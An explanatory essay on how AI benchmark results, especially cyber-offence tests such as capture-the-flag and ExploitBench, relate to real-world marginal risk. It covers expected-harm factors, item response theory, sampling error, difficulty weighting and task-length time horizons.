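# From AI Benchmark Scores to Real-World Marginal Risk: What a Gap Between Two Models Shows

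## What a benchmark score measures and what marginal risk means

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that testers use to score AI models, usually by the share of tasks each model solves. Benchmarks cover hacking, biology, programming and many other subjects, and governments and developers consult the results when they judge how dangerous a new model might be. They want to know the model's marginal risk, which is the expected harm it adds beyond what would occur with the tools people already have. No benchmark measures marginal risk directly. A gap of a few points between two models can accompany a large difference in risk, a small one or none, and determining which requires other evidence.

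*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, published in July 2026 by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports a typical gap between two models. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 70.5% of a set of 285 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately flawed program to recover a hidden piece of text. Anthropic's Mythos Preview solved 65.6%. The difference is 4.9 percentage points, or about fourteen challenges. The two scores have standard errors of 2.7 and 2.8 points, so if we treat them as independent, the gap is only about 1.3 times its own standard error, and chance could easily explain it.

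The order reverses, by a much wider margin, on the other hacking benchmark in the same report. ExploitBench, from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model must build the most powerful exploit (a program that takes advantage of a flaw) it can from each one. Mythos Preview scored 57.2% and GPT-5.5 scored 40.7%, so which model is better at hacking depends on the kind of hacking.

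The two percentages also count different things. A capture-the-flag challenge is all or nothing. ExploitBench gives partial credit along a ladder of sixteen achievements, from crashing the engine up to running any code one likes on the target. The effect of partial credit is plain in UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by the British AI Security Institute and its American counterpart. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, scored 32% on ExploitBench against 24% for GLM-5.2, the Chinese model that CAISI had assessed two weeks before. But Kimi K3 reached the top of the ladder on none of the 41 flaws, while the most capable models got there on about 20. Its eight-point lead came entirely from the lower rungs. Those points might help a skilled person who can finish the job, and they are worth much less to someone who can't. (CAISI's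 earlier report, incidentally, had GLM-5.2 at 21.4%, so one model's score on one benchmark differed by 2.6 points between two official documents.)

These gaps are already out of date. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that a later model scored 100% on ExploitBench. The benchmark is now saturated, meaning that leading models score too high for it to separate them.

### From the tasks to the ability

Testers publish such numbers because they expect them to hold beyond the particular tasks. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, separates two inferences. From 430 correct answers out of 500, one can estimate how the model would do on more questions of the same kind, and a bigger test improves the estimate. Concluding that the model "has strong reasoning ability" requires other evidence, because that claim also covers differently worded questions, other formats and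 the conditions of real use. For example, if the makers of a programming benchmark took their problems from a popular tutorial site, and the top-scoring models had trained on that site, the scores would measure memory even though they were stable and reproducible.

Safety benchmarks have a related problem. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 of them and found that 79% rely mainly or only on pass-or-fail rates. They object that people read these rates as probabilities of harm, although the rates leave out how severe a failure is and how often the situation arises outside the test. In one example, Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 95.1% of hateful or toxic ones, a gap of 2.7 points. Yu and colleagues multiplied each failure rate by how often such requests appear in a collection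 of real chatbot conversations, and got about 1 unrefused request per 100,000 queries for self-harm and about 7 for hate and toxicity.

### Marginal risk as a policy idea

Any claim about added risk needs a baseline, which is the situation without the model. Uplift is how much the model improves what a person or group can do, compared with that baseline. The amount of uplift does not determine the marginal risk. For example, a model that makes a million honest programmers faster provides a great deal of uplift but may cause very little harm.

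The term marginal risk became prominent in AI policy through a dispute about open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. A developer that releases one cannot recall it or monitor how people use it. A 2023 executive order required the US Commerce Department to report on their risks and benefits. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) recounts that Rishi Bommasani, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues had urged in a policy brief that people judge open models relative to closed models or existing technologies. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) turned that advice into a procedure. The assessor identifies the threat and the people behind it, establishes the risk and defences that exist without open models, and then looks for evidence that open models add risk. Finally, the assessor considers how easy it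 is to defend against the added risk and states the assumptions behind the assessment.

By this standard, six of the seven earlier studies they examined were incomplete. They also reached quite different conclusions for different harms. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers had long had tools for that. They judged it considerable for fake intimate images of real people, because open models let non-experts make such images and easily get around any guardrails. For the software judgment, they explicitly assumed that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically as models improved. That judgment covers the models of early 2024, and applying it to those of 2026 would require a new analysis.

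The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which wrote the Commerce Department's report, adopted the idea in July 2024. In NTIA's *Background* chapter, a risk counts as marginal only if it passes three tests. It must be greater with open weights than with closed ones, greater than the risk from search engines, smaller models and other existing technology, and additional to the risk from weights already in circulation. This definition is narrower than the general sense of the term because it excludes any harm that open and closed models cause equally, however large. NTIA cautioned that the existence of other unsafe systems does not make it wise to release one more. NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* recommended that the government not restrict open weights for the time being. Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024)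 quotes the agency as writing that, even with perfect forecasts of model performance, quantifying marginal risks would be "extremely difficult".

### Four factors of expected harm

For one kind of attack, the expected harm in a year is a product:

expected annual harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) builds its risk models from these four factors. It estimates each factor first for attackers who make little or no use of AI, then for attackers who have it. It notes that AI companies' safety policies set thresholds for what models can do, but that capability is only the source of a risk.

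An example with invented numbers shows how the factors interact. Suppose 100 attackers each make ten attempts a year, with a 2% chance of success and $0.5 million of damage per success. Of the 1,000 attempts, 20 are expected to succeed, so the expected harm is $10 million a year. If a model raises the chance of success to 3%, the expected harm rises by half, to $15 million. If the model also makes the attack easy enough that 150 people try it, the expected harm reaches $22.5 million. The extra attackers add $7.5 million, more than the $5 million added by the higher success rate, but this assumes that they succeed as often as the original 100. If they succeeded only 1% of the time, the total would be $17.5 million.

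A hacking benchmark bears directly on an attack's chance of success, but usually on only some of the steps that success requires. The 2% might combine a 40% chance of getting into a network with a 5% chance of completing everything that comes afterwards. If a model raises the chance of getting in, which is the step the benchmark resembles, from 40% to 60% and doesn't improve the later steps, the overall chance rises by one point, to 3%. The same 20-point gain on the later steps, from 5% to 25%, would raise the overall chance to 10%.

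A benchmark is at best indirect evidence about the other factors. If a model finishes a task cheaply and without help, attackers may make more attempts. How many people want to attack, and how much a successful attack harms the victim, depend on people and institutions, which a benchmark doesn't test.

### What stands between a score and harm

Benchmark tests often only loosely resemble real-world tasks. For example, Kimi K3 once completed The Last Ones, a cyber range (a simulated computer network for testing attacks safely). The range has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its builders deliberately included a way through. UK AISI and CAISI therefore concluded only that the model can attack small, weakly defended networks when someone directs it to and gives it initial access.

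Marginal risk also depends on who the attacker is and what they could already do. Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, a practitioner's newsletter, observed that opportunistic criminals still succeed by exploiting flaws that are years old. They have little need for zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the software's maker. A model that is good at developing new exploits therefore adds little to what these criminals can do, at least while the old flaws remain usable. But it could give an intelligence service the capability it lacked against a target that installs every update. In biology, Kapoor and colleagues similarly noted that a language model can describe dangerous pathogens accurately, but that accurate descriptions are also available on the public internet.

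The version of a model that is tested may also differ from the one an attacker can reach. CAISI tested the American models without their system-level safeguards, the filters that developers place around a model, because it wanted to measure the models' full capabilities. The public versions have those filters. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 is for general use and has strict safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5.1 is the same model with looser safeguards, for vetted users. The two scored 5.1 points apart on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of work at a computer's command line. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), from a software blog, attributes Fable's lower score to cyber safeguards that interfered with tasks unrelated to hacking. This gap between two versions of the same model is slightly larger than the one between GPT-5.5 and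 Mythos Preview.

GLM-5.2 solved only 39.3% of CAISI's capture-the-flag challenges, far behind GPT-5.5. But its weights are public, so people who run it on their own machines can get around its safeguards. An attacker whom OpenAI's filters would stop may well find GLM-5.2 more useful than GPT-5.5.

Software can't remove every obstacle to an attack. A biological weapon requires materials, equipment and practical skill, and Kapoor and colleagues noted that information might not be the main barrier. A gang that breaks into a company still has to negotiate a ransom and move the money. Existing spam filters catch some fraudulent messages whether a person or a model wrote them, and software makers can respond to new models by using them to find and fix flaws before anyone exploits them. A model might therefore raise the chance of a successful attack for some months and lower it afterwards, even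 though its benchmark score stays the same.

### Three comparisons

How much harm a model adds depends on what it is compared with. Take the invented totals again, and suppose that harm would be $10 million a year with no AI, $15 million with the best model already available, and $22.5 million once a new model is released. The new model adds $12.5 million compared with no AI, but only $7.5 million compared with the best model already available. Suppose a rival company also has a new model, which would have brought the total to $21.5 million if it had been released instead. The two new models differ by $1 million, and someone who saw only that figure might conclude that there was little to worry about.

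For a decision about release, the second comparison is usually the relevant one, since withholding a model does nothing about those that people already have. NTIA's condition about weights already in circulation follows this reasoning. But the reference point moves with every release. Mowshowitz (2026) raised this objection in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, when discussing Anthropic's biological tests of its November model. The results were modestly better than the previous model's. Mowshowitz thought it unlikely that this step had crossed a dangerous line, but doubted that the method would give advance notice of the step that did. If ten releases each raise expected harm by 5% over the previous one, the total increase is 63%, though each step looks minor. An assessor can guard against this by also comparing each model with a fixed baseline, such as no AI or the models of a particular year.

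CAISI's scores for GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview compare one new model with another. Measuring what either added to the tools already in circulation would require results for the best model attackers could use at the time, under the safeguards they would face. Comparing either with having no model would require measuring what people can do unaided, and a table of model scores does not include that measurement.

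## Statistical models of test scores: why equal point gaps are not equal differences in ability

A gain of ten percentage points can be a modest improvement or a very large one, depending on the starting score. A model that goes from solving 50% of a benchmark's tasks to solving 60% cuts its failures per hundred tasks from 50 to 40, while one that goes from 89% to 99% cuts them from 11 to 1.

Equal point gains can multiply the odds of success, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, by very different amounts. Going from 50% to 60% raises the odds from 1 to 1.5, a factor of 1.5. Going from 89% to 99% raises them from about 8.1 to 99, a factor of about 12.

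Odds are easy to confuse with probabilities. On one scale, 400 points mean tenfold odds, but a caption in The Decoder's news report *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* described this as a tenfold jump in the "probability of solving a task". A model that already solves a task half the time cannot become ten times as likely to solve it. Tenfold odds raise a 50% chance to 91% and a 5% chance to 34%.

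Some evidence suggests that odds carry over from one test to another better than points do. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compared six models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, with their scores on its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. A ten-point gap on the old test corresponded to about 13 points on the new one. Measured in the logarithm of the odds, gaps on the two tests were almost the same size. But with only six models, the comparison could not reliably detect a distortion smaller than about 25%.

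### The mix of easy and hard tasks

A benchmark score is an average over tasks, so the point gap between two models depends partly on the mix of tasks. Suppose model B's odds of success are three times model A's on every task. On tasks that A solves 50% of the time, B solves 75% (a gap of 25 points). On easy tasks that A solves 90% of the time, B solves about 96% (6 points), and on hard tasks that A solves 5% of the time, B solves about 14% (9 points).

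A benchmark of only the middling tasks would show the full 25-point gap. On a benchmark of half easy and half hard tasks, A would score 47.5% and B 55.0%, a gap of 7.5 points. Odds calculated from these two averages would be only 1.35 times as high for B as for A, even though the ratio is three on every task. The averages include many easy tasks that both models solve and many hard ones that both fail, which makes the models look more alike.

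Real benchmarks differ at least this much. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) notes that three models from 2025 scored between 87.6% and 91.5% on MATH 500, a set of mathematics problems. On one of the paper's own tasks, which requires a complete logical proof, the same models scored 35%, 49% and 94%. Difficulty alone can't explain this, because the top two models changed places. DeepSeek 3.1 was half a point ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro on MATH 500 but 45 points behind it on the proofs.

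In *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) calculated a limit on how much a benchmark's mix of task difficulties can distort the score gap between two models. They placed each task on a difficulty scale from 0 to 1 and measured how far, on average, the tasks would have to move along it to match the mix an evaluator cares about. The distortion is at most this distance multiplied by the fastest rate at which the gap changes with difficulty. MATH-500 is 0.164 away from an even spread of difficulties. If the gap never changes faster than 50 points over the full scale, the benchmark could misstate the evenly weighted gap by up to 8.2 points. An error of that size could reverse a five-point gap but not a ten-point one. A reversal also requires each model to be the better one at some level of difficulty.

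Sun and colleagues then estimated task difficulties for 25 popular benchmarks, in most cases by running 12 models of very different sizes up to 32 times on each task. In ten of the benchmarks, the difficulties were at least 0.1 away from an even spread. Eight had an empty stretch covering at least a tenth of the scale, where a model could improve without changing its score. In the 30-problem AIME 2025 mathematics competition, the five widest empty stretches cover about half the scale. They recommend an even spread only for evaluators who have no view about which difficulties matter. Risk assessors often do have a view, because the hardest step of an attack may be the one that stops most attackers.

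### Separating ability from difficulty

Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models that psychologists developed for human exams. It estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the tasks on one scale. The simplest version starts from an assumption about odds. Give each AI model an ability A and each task a difficulty D, both positive numbers, and let the odds of success be A divided by D. A model with three times the ability then has three times the odds on every task. Taking logarithms turns the division into a subtraction:

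ln(p / (1 − p)) = θ − δ

Here p is the chance of success, θ is the logarithm of the ability and δ is the logarithm of the difficulty. Solving for p gives

p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of success. If its ability is 1.1 higher, its odds are three to one, or a 75% chance. When two models attempt the same task, δ cancels out of the ratio of their odds, which depends only on the difference between their abilities. A given difference in θ therefore always corresponds to the same ratio of odds, while the same gap in percentage points can reflect different gaps in ability depending on where the scores fall on the curve.

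To fit the equation, an evaluator starts with a table that has a row for each model, a column for each task, and a 1 or 0 in each cell for success or failure. A computer then searches for the values of θ and δ that make the observed table most probable. At the best fit, each model's predicted probabilities add up to the number of tasks it solved. Suppose three tasks have difficulties of −1, 0 and 1, and a model solves two of them. At θ = 0.8, its predicted chances are 0.86, 0.69 and 0.45, which add up to 2, so its estimated ability is 0.8. The computer estimates difficulties from the columns in the same way, adjusting both sets of numbers until all the predicted totals match the observed ones.

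The ability estimate is the same whichever two of the three tasks the model solved. So if every model attempts every task and all tasks count equally, this version of IRT ranks the models exactly as their plain scores do and changes only the spacing between them. It becomes more useful when models have attempted different tasks, since 60% on a hard set may indicate more ability than 80% on an easy one. A model that solves every task has no finite estimate, because a higher ability would always fit the results better. Evaluators deal with this by including harder tasks or adding a mathematical penalty on extreme estimates.

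A second version adds a discrimination parameter, a, for each task:

p = σ(a(θ − δ))

A task's discrimination, a, is how sharply success on it separates stronger models from weaker ones. If two models' abilities differ by 1.1, the stronger model's odds of success are three times the other's on a task with a = 1, nine times on a task with a = 2, and only 1.7 times on a task with a = 0.5. A given gap in ability therefore no longer corresponds to a single odds ratio. A model's estimated ability also depends on which tasks it solved, because success on a highly discriminating task raises the estimate more.

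In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind applied this second equation to whole benchmarks instead of single tasks. They wanted to compare models that had never been tested on the same benchmarks. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α, so the predicted score is σ(α(C − D)). They collected 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and chose the values of C, D and α that minimised the squared differences between predicted and actual scores. Combining benchmarks of different difficulty reduces the problem of saturation and, as Epoch AI explains, the opposite problem, in which a bad model and a terrible one both score 0%. But Ho and colleagues think they still overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, on which almost every model scored near zero.

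### What the scale leaves out

Many sets of numbers fit such data equally well. Adding ten to every capability and every difficulty, or doubling them all and halving the slopes, leaves the predictions unchanged. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by convention, giving WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reading, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. The percentage difference between these numbers depends on where zero is set, so they don't show that GPT-5 is 66% more capable. On any of the equivalent scales, though, o1-mini, at 2.16 on this one, is about halfway between them.

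The scale doesn't measure harm either. Tripling the odds of success raises a 1% chance to 2.9% and a 40% chance to 67%. In a thousand attempts, that means about 19 extra successes in the first case and 267 in the second. These counts don't show how much damage each success does.

To know which case applies, one would need the difficulty of the real task on the same scale. The fitted statistical model estimates difficulty only for tasks that AI models have attempted, and human judgment does not appear to be a reliable substitute. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, estimated how difficult 22 AI models found the questions in GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. The estimates were only weakly related to the question writers' own difficulty labels. An expert who knows which stage of an attack stops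 most people may therefore be wrong about which stage would stop a model.

### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

In its May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, CAISI used the one-parameter equation because it was simple and predicted results well. CAISI then converted θ to a scale like that of chess ratings, on which a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten and a 200-point lead multiplies them by about three. GPT-5.5 scored 1260, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. These ratings imply that GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek solves half the time.

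Opus is 199 points above DeepSeek, which implies odds 3.1 times as high on any given task. The 95% intervals are about 28 points either way for each model. If the two errors are independent, the ratio could plausibly lie anywhere from 2.5 to 3.9. But the same evaluation also gives the two models' scores on nine benchmarks, and on none of them is the ratio as high as that:

| Benchmark | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus's odds ÷ DeepSeek's |
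|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | 63% | 46% | 2.0 |
| PortBench (software) | 60% | 44% | 1.9 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 46% | 32% | 1.8 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 79% | 74% | 1.3 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 91% | 90% | 1.1 |
| FrontierScience (science) | 72% | 74% | 0.9 |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 95% | 96% | 0.8 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 94% | 96% | 0.7 |
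| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | 92% | 97% | 0.4 |

Mixed difficulty probably explains part of the discrepancy. Threefold odds produce the largest gap, 28 points, on tasks where one model has a 36% chance of success and the other has a 64% chance. The 14-point gap on CTF-Archive-Diamond, the set of 285 hacking challenges, would result if half the challenges were at that level and the other half were near-certain successes or near-certain failures for both models. That seems quite plausible. For the five-point gap on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects, only 18% of the problems could be at that level. That is a stronger requirement, but not an absurd one for a benchmark on which all four models CAISI listed scored between 73% and 81%.

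Chance does not explain these two ratios well. Given the number of tasks, the 95% interval for the ratio is about 1.0 to 1.8 on SWE-Bench Verified and about 1.3 to 2.5 on CTF-Archive-Diamond.

The second of those intervals is too narrow, however, because DeepSeek did not attempt all 285 challenges. CAISI ran it on a subset and used the IRT equation to predict the missing results. The 32% therefore depends partly on the method we want to check. If the predictions drew on DeepSeek's results in other subjects, a model that was unusually good or bad at hacking would look more typical than it is.

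The result also depends on how CAISI weighted the benchmarks. It gave equal weight to each of its five subject areas, and to each benchmark within an area. Hacking thus accounts for a fifth of the total, as does mathematics, where DeepSeek did better than Opus. Someone worried only about cyberattacks would want a different number. But the weights don't explain the threefold odds. Averaging the logarithms of the nine ratios with the same weights gives a ratio of about 1.3. The fit would give a somewhat higher ratio, because near-perfect scores, such as those in mathematics, have little influence on it. CAISI also fitted its trend chart to 16 benchmarks, and Opus may have had a larger lead on the seven missing from the table.

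The remaining concern is poor fit, and the table gives clear reason to suspect it. Under the one-parameter equation, the model with the higher ability has the higher expected score on every benchmark, whatever its mix of tasks. DeepSeek scored higher than Opus on four of the nine. These leads are small, and luck could account for any one of them, but the overall pattern looks systematic. CAISI observed that DeepSeek was roughly level with leading American models on the benchmarks in DeepSeek's technical report. DeepSeek did worse on several benchmarks that the report left out, including some with non-public tasks. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it did not pick them to produce this result. A single score of 800 averages over these two groups of benchmarks, so it doesn't describe DeepSeek's performance on either group very well.

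The threefold figure is best read as a summary of one collection of tests. For hacking alone, the figure of 1.8 on CTF-Archive-Diamond is closer to the evidence, though it calls for caution because it involves imputation.

### Testing the assumptions

The simplest form of IRT assumes that a single ability underlies all the results, that the same tasks are hard for all models, and that success on one task is unrelated to success on another once ability and difficulty are known.

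In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested the first assumption on safety benchmarks, which measure how a model behaves rather than what it can do. They ran 192 models on eight benchmarks with 5,255 items, covering refusals of harmful requests, needless refusals of harmless ones, and truthfulness. A single underlying factor explained 47% of the variation in the models' estimated abilities, and three factors explained 77%. Models that did well on two of the tests of refusing harmful requests tended to do badly on the test of answering harmless ones, so a single "safety" score would combine results that tend to move in opposite directions. Discrimination varied about tenfold within every benchmark, and statistical tests rejected equal discrimination on all eight.

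Skills may fit a single scale better than safety behaviour does. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, Ho and colleagues' single capability number explained 81% of the variation on average. But Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-Bench Verified, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, a test that uses images, while Gemini models did better than predicted there. Ho and colleagues took this pattern as weak evidence that the companies train for different strengths. Such specialisation matters for risk because a model could be dangerous in one subject and have an unremarkable overall score.

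The evidence against a shared order of difficulty is more direct. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) analysed the answers of 1,348 mostly older models to 5,761 questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. A small Phi-3 model answered 3,253 correctly and a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model answered 3,239, but on 2,158 questions exactly one of the two was right.

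That last number is weaker evidence than it seems, because two equally able models that each had a 56% chance of answering each question correctly would disagree on about half of them by luck alone. The results for particular tasks are much stronger evidence. Phi scored 92% and DeepSeek 56% on a task about the order of adjectives, while Phi scored 22% and DeepSeek 56% on one about geometric shapes. With 250 questions in each task, chance does not produce differences that large in opposite directions.

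Some of the differences had little to do with reasoning. On a task with yes-or-no answers, one model got all 122 of the "yes" questions right and none of the 128 "no" questions, and another did the reverse. They scored 49% and 51%, the same as a model would by always giving one answer. Luo and colleagues estimated how much such tendencies contributed to each model's score and removed that part. Phi fell from 396th place to 814th, and DeepSeek rose from 344th to 97th. It isn't clear that the new ranking is better. In a separate experiment with 17 models, a similar correction made the ranking agree less with the one obtained by scoring the full text of the answers.

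The independence assumption fails when tasks have something in common. For example, ExploitBench's 41 flaws are all in the same JavaScript engine, so a model with good knowledge of the engine has an advantage on all of them. Statisticians account for this by calculating how many independent tasks would give the same amount of information. If 40 tasks come in eight groups of five, and results within a group have a correlation of 0.5, they give about as much information as 13 independent tasks.

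Even when the assumptions hold, the estimates can be unreliable. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) simulated test results under 18,000 conditions so they could compare the estimates with the true abilities. AI benchmarks have few models and many tasks, unlike human exams, which typically have thousands of test-takers. The standard fitting methods could become too slow for large benchmarks, and the faster ones could produce unreliable rankings when there were few models or their abilities were close together. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues saw the same problem in real data. They fitted the equation to half their models, picked the 25 most discriminating items from one benchmark, and checked those items on the other half. The items kept only 28% of their apparent discrimination, which rose to 68% with a penalty on extreme values. CAISI's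 fit used 35 models, but it is less vulnerable to this particular error because it estimated no discrimination parameters.

### Does IRT smuggle in a theory of ability?

Jo and Wilson (2026) argue in *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* that a fitted ability depends on a theory of what ability is, so it is not simply a more accurate version of a score. Under the two-parameter equation, two models with equal scores can receive different abilities because they failed different questions. A plain average also depends on a theory, which is that every question is equally informative. Other theories from psychology describe a test-taker by a list of separate skills, some of which may depend on others.

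Jo and Wilson applied four such theories to the same results from seven open models. The average and IRT mostly agreed on the ranking, but IRT separated some models that the average could not. Two skill-based theories gave noticeably different scores for social reasoning, because one counted errors as poor social reasoning that the other could attribute to a lack of world knowledge. Jo and Wilson also argue that all these theories treat mistakes as random, whereas a language model's mistakes often depend systematically on the question's wording.

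One reply is that a benchmark is a working tool and needs no theory as long as it is useful. Ho and colleagues roughly agree. They write that capability is "of course" not a single number, but defend treating it as one because the assumption is simple and gives plausible results. Jo and Wilson accept such uses, but point out that people go on to cite the numbers for other purposes. Another reply is that evaluators should care about predicting events outside the test, such as accidents and misuse, and not about what the number means. Jo and Wilson agree that prediction should be the final test. This second reply seems right for marginal risk, but it doesn't justify the existing scales. Ho and colleagues and CAISI checked their equations against other benchmark results, and good predictions of those results do not establish that the scale predicts success in a real attack.

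### How much of a gap is chance

Sampling error is a more ordinary problem, and often the largest one when a benchmark is small. If a model solves a share p of N independent tasks, the standard error of its score is √(p(1 − p)/N). The standard error of the gap between two models is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate.

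If two models each score around 50% on 40 tasks, each score has a standard error of 7.9 points and the gap between them has a standard error of 11.2, which gives a 95% interval of plus or minus 22 points around the observed gap. A ten-point lead could therefore reflect anything from a true deficit of 12 points to a true lead of 32. With 285 tasks, the interval narrows to plus or minus 8 points. Halving the interval takes four times as many tasks, which is expensive when experts have to write each one.

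Small benchmarks cause a further difficulty because the usual formula for a score's margin of error relies on the central limit theorem, which guarantees a bell-shaped error only for large samples. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested the formula on simulated results. With 100 tasks, intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time, and with fewer tasks they contained it less often. If a model solves 40 tasks out of 40, the formula gives an error of zero, whereas the Wilson interval, one of the alternatives the paper recommends, extends down to 91%.

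Odds are more sensitive to single tasks near the top of the scale. On a test of 100 tasks, a model that fails two has odds of 49 and a model that fails one has odds of 99, so one task roughly doubles the odds. The twelvefold improvement in odds from 89% to 99% would be only about sixfold if the better model had failed one more task. Fitted abilities are uncertain for the same reason. CAISI and its British counterpart gave Kimi K3 a wider interval than other models because its cyber rating was based only on ExploitBench's 41 tasks.

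The right interval also depends on the claim. NIST distinguishes benchmark accuracy, performance on the particular questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, performance on the wider population of similar questions. Running a model many times on the same questions can make the estimate of benchmark accuracy almost exact, but generalized accuracy stays uncertain because the questions are only a sample. Two models can therefore differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Claims about risk need at least generalized accuracy, since no attacker will face the benchmark's own challenges.

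Evaluators can often narrow the interval on a gap without writing new tasks. Both models usually attempt the same tasks, so evaluators can compare them using only the tasks on which their results differed. GPT-5.5 led Mythos Preview by 4.9 points on the 285 hacking challenges, which is about 1.3 standard errors if the scores are treated as independent. If the two models had different results on a fifth of the challenges, the lead would be 1.9 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. If they differed on only a tenth, it would be 2.6, and chance would be an unlikely explanation. Evaluators need the task-by-task results to know how often the models differed, because the overall percentages would be the same in both cases.

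## Weighting tasks by difficulty, and stating gaps as task length or months

Task-by-task results also show which tasks each model solved. A plain percentage ignores this, so a model that solves ten easy challenges ties with one that solves ten hard ones. Evaluators can instead give more weight to tasks that took people longer. For hacking challenges, these times come from contests, where organisers record when the first team solved each one. In Cybench, a benchmark of 40 contest challenges, first-solve times run from a few minutes to more than 24 hours.

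First-solve times predicted the success of early models fairly well. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) describes a government test of five models from 2024. Every model reliably solved at least 11 of the 14 challenges with first-solve times of up to 32 minutes, and the models rarely solved anything harder. The measure is rough, though, because it records only the fastest team's time, and that team may have spent part of it on other challenges.

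Suppose two models each attempt five challenges:

| First-solve time | Model A | Model B | Weight by minutes | Weight by rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | solved | failed | 10 | 1 |
| 20 minutes | solved | solved | 20 | 2 |
| 30 minutes | failed | solved | 30 | 3 |
| 2 hours | failed | solved | 120 | 4 |
| 5 hours | solved | failed | 300 | 5 |

Both models solve three of the five challenges, so both score 60%. Weighting the challenges by difficulty can put either model ahead, depending on the weights. If each challenge counts in proportion to its minutes, A scores 330 out of 480, or 69%, and B scores 170, or 35%. If the evaluator instead ranks the challenges by difficulty and gives them one to five points, A scores 8 out of 15, or 53%, and B scores 9, or 60%.

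Weighting by minutes also makes the result depend heavily on the five-hour challenge, which carries 63% of the total weight. The effective number of challenges, calculated by squaring the sum of the weights and dividing by the sum of the squared weights, is only 2.2. The weighted score is therefore about as precise as an unweighted score on two challenges. Weighting by rank gives an effective number of 4.1.

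Choosing weights for a risk assessment takes judgment. A is more worrying if serious harm depends on the hardest step, but B may be more worrying if harm comes from many moderately hard attacks. Weighting every step equally is also a judgment. UK AISI and CAISI did this with the 32 steps of The Last Ones when they reported that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the leading American models reached step 28.5. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* points out that the later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge, so Kimi K3 probably did less than 53% (17/32) of the work.

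### Measuring ability by task length

Task length can also replace the percentage. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled human would take, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), from the research non-profit METR, introduced the measure and found that the horizon of leading models on software tasks had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

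To estimate a horizon, evaluators time skilled people on a set of tasks and run the model on the same tasks. They then fit a curve in which the chance of success falls as the human time t rises:

p = σ(β(ln h − ln t))

This resembles the two-parameter IRT equation, but it uses the logarithm of human time instead of an estimated difficulty, and the slope β belongs to the model rather than the task. A computer fits β and h, the 50% horizon, in the same way. The odds of success on a task of length t are (h/t)^β. A model with a three-hour horizon and a slope of 1 has odds of three to one (75%) on a one-hour task and one to four (20%) on a twelve-hour task.

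The slope determines how quickly reliability falls as tasks get longer. A success rate of 80% requires odds of 4, so this model's 80% horizon is a quarter of three hours, or 45 minutes. With a slope of 0.5, it would be 11 minutes. Two models with the same 50% horizon can therefore differ greatly in which tasks they finish reliably. Horizons are measured by how long a task takes a person, and a model with a three-hour horizon may take only minutes to do a three-hour task.

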